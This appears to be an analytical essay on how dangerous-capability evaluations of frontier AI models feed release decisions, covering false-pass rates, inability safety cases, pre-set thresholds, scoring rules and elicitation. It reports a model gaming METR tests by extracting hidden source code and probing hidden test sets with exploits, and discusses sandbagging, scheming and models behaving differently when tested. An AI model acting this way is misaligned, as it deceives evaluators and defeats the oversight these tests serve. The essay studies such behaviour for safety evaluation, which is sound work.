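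All this assumes the attempts are independent, but test prompts usually aren't. Writers often base many of them on a few templates, so a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. By Kaur's formula, with 25 variations per template and even a modest correlation between them, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

The rule also assumes that the test attempts are a random sample of the attempts that matter, but real attackers don't choose their attempts at random. They drop what fails, build on what partly works, and may bring tools and knowledge that the testers never considered. If the model's dangerous answers come mostly from kinds of prompts that the test hardly covers, a clean run puts no upper bound on how often an attacker who uses those prompts will succeed.

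Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This counts less against the benchmarks because they imitate attackers, while the queries came from ordinary users. Kaur concedes this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

Testers can get much more evidence from fewer attempts if each attempt is a full campaign by a skilled person. Kaur counts a campaign as one trial however many prompts it contains, since each prompt depends on the answers before it. Suppose a team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and wrongly report success against 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, a 10% chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1.2%, which is within the 2% limit. If the team's graders were so lenient that it instead reported success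 against 85% of safe models, the same failure would lower the chance only to 6.9%.

This calculation requires knowing how often the team detects the capability in models that have it. To measure that rate, testers need a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Even a measured rate would be too optimistic if the new model behaves differently when it detects a test.

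### An inability argument, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, spelled out how a company might get from test scores to a claim about cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. They chose an inability argument because it was the simplest kind and because developers were already relying on such arguments, often without stating them. Theirs runs roughly as follows:

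1. The company identifies the easiest ways in which the model could help cause serious harm. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.
2. The company chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them.
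3. Experiments with people, or the opinions of experts, establish what an apprentice would score.
4. The model scores below that level in every relevant set-up, which might include working alone with software tools and working alongside a person.
5. The testers drew out what the model could do, so the low scores reflect inability.
6. The model therefore can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level. If it can't help with the other easy attacks either, it probably can't help with harder ones, so it poses no unacceptable risk from conventional cyberattacks.

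The sixth step covers only conventional attacks. Nobody can test for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, so Goemans and colleagues would have the company watch for new kinds after release and take the model offline if one appeared. Even this model inability argument therefore depends partly on monitoring and withdrawal. The argument works badly for a company that lets anyone download its model, since the company can't take back the copies.

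*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but doesn't claim that such a case would be sound or sufficient, even for near-term systems.

### The premises a score can't supply

The model's score appears only in the fourth step of the argument. The other premises need separate evidence, and Goemans and colleagues don't support all of them. For example, they assume that they have identified every aspect of the proxy tasks that matters. They also warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly.

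Barnett and Thiergart (2024) focus on hidden premises like these in *Declare and Justify*. They argue that a pass depends on evaluators having considered every relevant threat, chosen valid proxies and drawn out the model's abilities. They count a proxy task as valid only if a model that fails it must also be unable to do the dangerous task. If the model could help someone break into a power station by a route that needs none of the skills tested by the proxy tasks, failing them would not show that the model was unable to help. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development when the justification is inadequate.

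They think developers might manage this for misuse by people, but they see no clear way to do it for a model acting on its own. Such a model might find threats no human has noticed, or carry out an attack without the skills a human would need.

Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, goes further, arguing that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. One success proves that the model can do a task, but any number of failures might mean only that nobody has yet found the right method.

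A test can't prove that no method will ever get dangerous help out of a model, but a release doesn't always need that proof. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with $50,000 and six months. A company worried about that person needs good evidence that people with such resources would fail. A test can provide that evidence if the testers are at least as good as the attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model.

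Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. They suggest that testers could have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. The company then has to keep attackers from getting the same advantages, so its pass depends on nobody stealing the model. It is easiest for testers to outdo amateur attackers and hardest to outdo states. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations would miss important threats or underestimate models' capabilities.

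A conclusion can be doubtful even when each of its premises is plausible. Barrett and colleagues calculated that to be 95% sure of a seven-part fragment of the cyber template, someone would have to be 99.3% sure of each part. If they are only 95% sure of each part, and the doubts are independent, their confidence in the whole falls to about 70%.

The conclusion of a broken argument may still be true, so that doesn't mean a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. The calculation also assumes that every part has to hold. Barrett and colleagues suggest that companies might do better to support the same claim with several different arguments, so that it could still have support if one failed. This works only if the arguments would fail for different reasons, and two sets of tests run by the same people in the same way might well fail together.

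Google DeepMind has published an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting on its own, couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence for a claim by comparing how likely the test results would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model didn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them at the level that would matter in use.

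The reviewers declined to put numbers on this because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. The same caution applies to the Bayes calculation. For a claim like DeepMind's, nobody knows whether the false-pass rate is 5% or 60%, and choosing a figure wouldn't make the result more reliable. The formula is still useful for identifying the false-pass rate as the missing figure.

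Some safety engineers think these arguments rely too much on tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and that the absence of crashes during testing is only part of the case. They criticise AI safety cases, including the cyber template, for concentrating on tests of the finished model, and warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a rubber stamp.

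The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer can calculate a good deal about an engine before running it, whereas AI developers mostly learn what a model can do by testing it. Still, the way a model was developed can be evidence that it lacks a capability. If a company deliberately left dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and could show that it had, outsiders would have a reason to expect the model to lack the skill before seeing any test scores. In Bayesian terms, they would start with a lower prior probability that the model is dangerous.

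*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's case to rely less on inability and mainly on controls and other safeguards. It lists many objections that would defeat an inability argument on its own, such as the chance that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. These objections weaken the reworked case less, and the paper argues that there is good reason to remove the inability argument altogether.

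## Thresholds fixed before the test

A false-pass rate means little unless the testers have already settled what counts as a pass. If they settle it after seeing the score, even an excellent test can end with the approval of a dangerous model. A company has to fix four things in advance:

- the capability that matters, such as helping a novice make a known virus
- the score that counts as reaching it
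- the scoring rules, which turn the model's raw answers into that score
- what the company will do if the model reaches the score

Suppose Alder's next model answers 64 of the 100 virus questions correctly, when the threshold is supposed to be 60. Executives who want to release it could try to change the capability being tested, the threshold, the grading, or the response to a model that crosses the threshold. They might argue that troubleshooting was never the real worry, because a novice also has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. They might notice that working virologists average 70 on the same questions and decide that 70 is the natural threshold. They might ask for stricter grading that deducts six marks for answers that left out a step, which lowers the score to 58. Or they might accept that the model has crossed the threshold but say the right response is closer monitoring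 after release.

Alder's staff can do all of this without lying. A reasonable person could believe each of these claims, and some may be true. But Alder looked for them only because the model scored 64, and nobody would have regraded the answers if it had scored 35.

This freedom can ruin a good test. Suppose only 5% of dangerous models pass the test, and each of the four choices gives the company a 30% chance of finding a respectable reason to overturn a bad result. If those chances are independent, the company will find at least one reason about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), so about 77% of dangerous models will pass. If the chance of danger was 10% before the test, a pass on the original test would have lowered it to 0.6%, but a pass with this much freedom lowers it only to about 8%.

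### What happened in heart trials

Medical researchers have had the same problem, except that they usually hope to find an effect and AI developers hope not to. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

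Investigators registered all the later trials in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publishing the results, and had to declare their main outcome in advance. Nobody had registered the earlier trials in advance, so their investigators could measure many outcomes and then present the most successful one as the main finding. 23% of the earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome.

The later trials give the best reason to think that this freedom mattered. In 12 of the 25, investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the one they had declared. If they had been free to choose the measure afterwards, they might have reported almost half of these trials as successes.

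Still, the study can't show that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. All the later trials were registered in advance and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help.

What the trials measured doesn't explain the fall either. Ten of the 17 early successes in their list measured things like blood pressure, weight or the state of the arteries, which are easier to change than the number of people who die or have heart attacks. But among the trials that measured deaths or illness, by a rough count, 7 of 14 early ones found a benefit and only 1 of 21 later ones did.

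Other comparisons are mixed. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 89% of unregistered trials reported favourable results, against 64% of registered ones, though only 35 trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* looked at new cancer drugs and found no such difference. It suggests that researchers may have been quicker to register trials they expected to go well. AI companies could similarly declare thresholds only for tests they expect their models to pass.

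### Three scores for one model

Scoring rules can matter as much as the threshold, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need to do a software task that the model can complete half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests. METR calculated the result in three ways:

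| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a developer had promised extra safeguards at a 40-hour threshold, it could have decided whether the promise applied by choosing which of the three figures to use. METR already had a standard rule of counting cheating as failure, and it also published the other two figures.

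A scoring rule fixed in advance can still be wrong. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when a test measures how much honest work a model can do. In a test for danger, the same rule lowers the score of a model that is good at getting around restrictions, which may be the skill to worry about. Counting every cheat as a success is also wrong, because reading the answer to a problem doesn't show that the model could have solved it.

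METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. That judgment may well have been sound, but METR didn't reach it by comparing a score with a threshold.

The number of attempts a model gets is also a scoring rule. Google DeepMind reported that a model scored about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the same model would have been below it on the first score and above it on the second.

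### Scores without a threshold

Some companies have published a score and a conclusion without explaining how the score led to the conclusion. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, meaning that strong models would soon all score too high for the test to distinguish between them. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it didn't place o3 at the High level. It didn't explain how it had reached that conclusion or what result would have led to a different one.

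OpenAI may have been right to rate o3 below the High threshold, since a model can answer questions better than an expert without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. But if beating experts on these tests wasn't enough for High, it is hard to see what score would have been. The tests may have been useful for tracking progress, but they couldn't have been the reason OpenAI rated o3 below High.

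Other developers had similar problems that year. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology and related fields. It supported this with results from six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

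OpenAI soon stopped trying to keep its leading models below High in biology. It treated ChatGPT agent, and then its GPT-5 reasoning model, as High. That made the missing threshold for High less important, but the same question now arises one level up, at Critical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) is better organised. It separates the tests used to assess High biological capability from those used to assess Critical capability, and lists other tests as informational only, so readers can see which tests were meant to inform which decision.

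Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely it is that experiments will support particular hypotheses. The test uses 21 results that academics hadn't yet made public. Testers call a test exploratory for the same reason that drug researchers call an outcome secondary, which is to signal that the main conclusion shouldn't rest on it. But the label is only useful if the testers apply it before they see the score. Otherwise, a company could call any alarming result exploratory.

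Sorting the tests by level doesn't settle how to combine their results, which were mixed for GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two new models. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High-level biology tests and made a small net gain on the Critical-level ones. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. OpenAI placed the model at High. Zvi doubted that it belonged at Critical but wasn't confident.

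A company with results from five evaluators can usually find one that supports whatever it wants to do. It would have less freedom to choose if it committed to a rule beforehand, such as applying stronger safeguards if any one evaluator's result is above the threshold. OpenAI's framework already calls for setting an indicative threshold before each automated test. If OpenAI publishes those thresholds with a date, or gives them to an outsider to hold until the results are in, anyone can check its conclusions against them.

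### What a company has promised to do

A company also needs to specify what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, and most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed were vague about this. They published quotations and reasons for every score. The lowest total was 8%, for Cohere. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

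No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time. Without a published record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company had learned something or just lowered its standards.

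Campos, the critic who wanted numerical limits on risk, co-wrote the assessment, and its criteria adapt an earlier proposal by him and others. So it isn't surprising that frameworks without numerical limits did badly. Someone who thinks such numbers are premature would weight the criteria differently, but should still be bothered by the unexplained changes, because a company can record its changes whether or not it can put a number on the risk.

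When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it replaced its fixed rule for release with a broader judgment by the same two officers, which made the consequence of a test result harder to predict. An outsider can no longer name a finding that would keep a model off the market until Anthropic adds safeguards, and has to wait for the officers' judgment. The case for the change is that a strict rule is awkward to apply when nobody is sure which side of the threshold a model is on, and that a Risk Report can also take account of dangers that a list of thresholds leaves out.

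OpenAI's framework has an exception for competition. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to meet four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has really changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
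3. It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It still keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The second condition is valuable because outsiders can check it. The third is weaker than it sounds. If a reckless rival has already made dangerous help easy to get, one more source may add little to the overall risk, but the next company can reason the same way. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

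The fourth condition would slow that fall but not prevent it, assuming "more protective" means more protective than the rival. Suppose two companies each promise to stay a little safer than a third, more careless one. If the third relaxes its safeguards, the other two can relax theirs too without breaking their promises.

### When a threshold turns out to be wrong

People who set thresholds in advance know less than they will later, so some of their thresholds will be wrong. Withholding a harmless model because of a threshold that everyone now knows was too strict would be foolish, but releasing a dangerous model because the threshold was too generous would be much worse.

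Even experts can misjudge how long a test will stay difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute was making a forecast, not setting a threshold for release, but a company that had used such a break-in to mark a distant level of danger would have had to rethink its scale within months.

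Companies should therefore be able to revise their thresholds. They should publish the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, and apply any looser threshold only to later models. Because the current model's release depends on the threshold, its score may have prompted the company to look for a reason to loosen it. That reason may still be good, but if so, it will also justify the looser threshold for the next model.

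Waiting has a downside, but it is often small. OpenAI published its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the GPT-6.2 system card less than eleven weeks later. At that pace, a company that has set a threshold too low might lose one product cycle on one model. A company that released new models every two years would have a stronger case against waiting.

However, a company that discovers its threshold was too generous should apply a stricter one to the current model at once, since passing a test never obliges anyone to release a model. Tightening a threshold should face fewer restrictions than loosening one, because a company with a product to sell is much more likely to fool itself into loosening.

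A company also has to set its thresholds before anyone there has a good idea of the result. Developers can test early versions of a model during training. If one of those versions scores 58 and the company then raises the threshold for the finished model from 60 to 75, it has technically set the threshold before the final test. Medical researchers have a similar problem with trials registered after the investigators have begun collecting the main results. A company could avoid this problem by recording its thresholds before training begins, or at least before it runs any similar tests on an early version.

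### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Every capability threshold depends on a view about how much risk other people should have to bear. Stelling and colleagues propose that each company first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. The company would then work out how the harm might happen, which test results would put the risk above that limit, and how well its safeguards would have to work to bring the risk back below it.

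Suppose the limit is a 1% chance per year that a model enables one more attack that kills thousands of people. If 20 people a year would seriously attempt such an attack, the model must not raise each person's chance of success by more than about 0.05 percentage points. Testers then have to estimate what test score corresponds to that much help.

Nobody knows whether the number of attackers is two, 20 or 200, so the resulting threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. That is a good reason to keep using capability thresholds, which are easier to test. But the calculation can show that a threshold implies a risk nobody would accept. Karnofsky's example was a model that gives a malicious amateur more than a 10% chance of success. If there were 20 such people a year, a company that required no protections until a model reached that threshold could be allowing nearly two successful attacks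 a year.

A company is badly placed to choose the limit by itself, even if its executives are honest, because it can't lose more than it owns and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that. If a dangerous release would harm society a thousand times as much as a safe one would benefit it, the earlier rule for weighing benefit against loss gives a limit of about 0.1% on the chance of danger. If the company would bear only a twentieth of the loss but get the whole benefit, the same rule applied to its own interests gives a limit of about 2%, which is twenty times as high.

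The company's customers also benefit, as do patients if the model helps to cure a disease, which strengthens the case for release. Someone has to weigh all this on behalf of people who are neither shareholders nor customers, and a government has a much better claim to do that than a company does. The government could set the limit on risk and let companies, which know more about their models, work out which test scores meet it. If a company set both, it could keep all its promises by choosing thresholds too high for any model to reach.

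Current law only partly holds developers to thresholds set in advance. Stelling and colleagues report that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of them, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. Enforcing a company's own framework makes it harder for the company to abandon a threshold quietly, but also gives it a reason to write vague thresholds, which are harder to violate.

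### A threshold shared by rivals

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed thresholds that every leading developer would share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each word or piece of a word that comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed. Lower scores mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would score about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

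The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a later model began solving open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been setting its models, and the company expects more "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor what AI is doing. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

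The proposal has two advantages. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so the limit could restrain model development, which a release test can't do. If every developer accepted the same limit, none would need an exception for careless rivals.

Pachocki's proposal to tie AI limits to perplexity still lacks most of what a threshold needs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he didn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The scoring rules would also need work, because developers use different training data and divide text into pieces differently. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't use to check them.

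It is also unclear what a model with a given perplexity can do. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from further training after the initial stage and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and his proposal allows other measurements. Those would have to include tests of what the finished model can do, and developers would have to agree on thresholds for those tests too.

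## Whether the test drew out what the model can do

A threshold of 60 offers little protection if a model that could have scored 80 scores 35 because the testers never let it search the web. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get the most out of a model, and weak elicitation can reverse a test's result.

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. At first GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type, and Meta concluded that current language models weren't likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Then researchers on a project called Naptime gave the same model better software to work with. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

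### Prompts and tools

Changing the prompt is the cheapest kind of elicitation, since it takes little except staff time. Testers can reword a question, show the model solved examples or ask it to reason step by step. This prevents a false pass when a model has the skill but misinterprets the task. Testers can't rely on a standard list of prompts, though. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that different models responded to different prompts, and that some improved after prompts unrelated to the task.

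Tools matter more when the task has many steps. Agent software runs a model in a loop, so the model can give a command, see what happens and try something else. Without it, the model has to get a whole attack right in one answer, a restriction no real attacker would impose. Engineers have to build this software and read the records of failed attempts to find out whether the model or the set-up was at fault.

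The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to make that kind of judgment about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before it reached the industrial part. So its failure was poor evidence that it couldn't attack the equipment.

### Computing time and repeated attempts

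Most tests limit how long a model can work, often by capping the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) it can read and write. If the limit is too low, a model that would have finished the job with more time gets a false pass.

AISI and Irregular, a security company, measured how the token limit affects success on cyberattack tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the testers raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

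In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models' time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The paper defines the horizon more strictly than METR does, requiring a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a low budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

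If a model's score is still rising when its token budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

More computing time doesn't always help, though. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on very hard mathematics problems and on expert questions from many fields, but by only 0.3 points on a software benchmark and a medical one. The software benchmark already had a generous budget, so there was less to gain.

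The same study let models submit new answers after a first attempt. Resubmitting raised scores on every benchmark, even when nobody told the model whether its last answer was right. On the expert questions, it added about 9 points without that information and 25 points with it.

A real hacker often finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while someone trying to grow a virus might need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether one piece of advice was any good. Evaluators should therefore usually tell the model when it has succeeded in a cyber test, but doing so in a biology test could overstate the danger.

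Repeated attempts also favour the attacker, who may need only one success. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Evaluators still pay a lot in total, because they need many tasks and several runs of each. But an attacker with $50,000, the sum in Karnofsky's example, could pay for about 5,000 runs against a single target at the average cost.

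Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in every 1,000 attempts. It has a 90% chance of failing 100 test runs in a row, yet someone who made 5,000 independent attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that gives its model one attempt at each task, on a small budget, is simulating an attacker with far fewer resources than that person.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes at different token limits. As the limit increases, the cost per success falls at first, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. The limit with the lowest cost per success is roughly where an attacker trying to save money would stop. An attacker who doesn't care about money might continue, so this limit is only a sensible minimum for a test.

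### Removing refusals and training for harm

Refusals can hide a model's knowledge, as they did in Birch's test, so testers need a version without refusal training. The developer has to make that version and keep it secure, and outside evaluators can rarely get one for a closed model without the developer's help.

Testers can go further by fine-tuning the model (training it more) on the dangerous task itself. This catches skills that no prompt brings out. It is also the most expensive method, because it needs computing power and good examples, and it leaves the company with a more dangerous model to guard.

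OpenAI used both methods before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and train further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They then tried to do what this attacker would do.

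They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which they had inserted mistakes for it to find. The released version scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological weapons, because it refused them all. The retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20% on those questions, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

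The cyber training achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on harder ones didn't clearly improve, and it never completed a simulated network attack without hints. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought so many attempts might be practical for someone searching for flaws in private, but would discourage anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

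OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, its own closed model, which it had placed below the High threshold. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. The two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released version would have been, because it covers what a capable attacker could do with the download. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple agent software, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. The comparison also depends on o3 being below High, and OpenAI had never explained what score would have counted as High. The results are weaker evidence that gpt-oss was safe than that it was no more dangerous than o3.

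### As good as the people who would misuse the model

These methods can't all be compulsory for every test. Elicitation is adequate if the testers do at least as well as the attackers, and this standard has to hold for as long as the permission lasts. What this requires depends on the access that the opponent has:

| What the opponent can do | What the testers should do, at least |
|---|---|
| Send requests to the model | Use the best known prompts, tools and agent software on a version that doesn't refuse, with as many attempts as the opponent could afford |
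| Fine-tune the model through the company's own service | Do all of that, and fine-tune the model on the dangerous task |
| Download or steal the model | Do all of that, with as much money, data and skill as the opponent could bring to the training |

Testers need a version that doesn't refuse even in the first case, since an inability argument can't rely on refusals.

The standard also answers the complaint that fine-tuning is unfair because it can teach a model a skill it didn't have. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself. For example, a model doesn't show that it can translate French words if the prompt includes a French–English dictionary. By that definition, fine-tuning can give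 too high a score. But if attackers can fine-tune the model too, it makes no difference to their victims whether the training revealed the skill or taught it.

The hardest part of the standard is the time limit. Different methods raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100% without any change to the model. A company whose model stays on the market for a year has to match the attackers of a year from now, and a company that publishes a model for download has to match attackers for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

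### The case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In 2025 Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do the two- to eight-hour software tasks that the company used as a warning sign for automated AI research. Part of its evidence came from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. In Anthropic's tests on some of these problems, the new model scored 24% and its predecessor, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scored 21%.

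Anthropic got 24% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three points more than from its predecessor. METR had already got 51% from the predecessor, 30 points more than Anthropic did. If better elicitation explained most of that 30-point difference, Anthropic's 24% was almost useless as evidence of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do.

Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its internal infrastructure. That may be true, and the two organisations may also have calculated or reported their scores differently. But Anthropic didn't say how much of the gap came from these differences, and a reader needed to know that before relying on the result.

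There were other signs of weak testing. Anthropic ran one task only four times, although the results varied a lot between runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it counted only the problems the model solved at the first attempt. It had earlier planned to count this kind of task as solved if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model easily. The earlier rule was better for ruling out a danger, although counting a single attempt makes sense for measuring whether a model works reliably today.

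Claude 3.7 Sonnet may well have been unable to do the work, and Anthropic may have had other good reasons to think so, but nobody could tell that from these scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a test configuration unless it describes the elicitation. It also cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, elicitation changes scores much more than a new version of the model does.

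### Hiding a skill to see whether testers find it

Testers can check their methods on a model they know has a hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, and compared the results to the models' scores when given the password.

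On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed well short of its real ability, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

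The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only someone who can recognise and reward right answers, not examples of them. This often worked, but it failed on mathematics when the locked model gave too few right answers to reward.

Later studies have given mixed results. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted the internal activity of eleven locked models without retraining them. This recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between the models' hidden and visible performance, about as much as fine-tuning does. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) had found that fine-tuning worked but a simpler kind of internal adjustment didn't. However, the new adjustment depends on how someone made the model underperform, so one that works on a model trained to hide a skill won't necessarily work on a model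 told to hide it.

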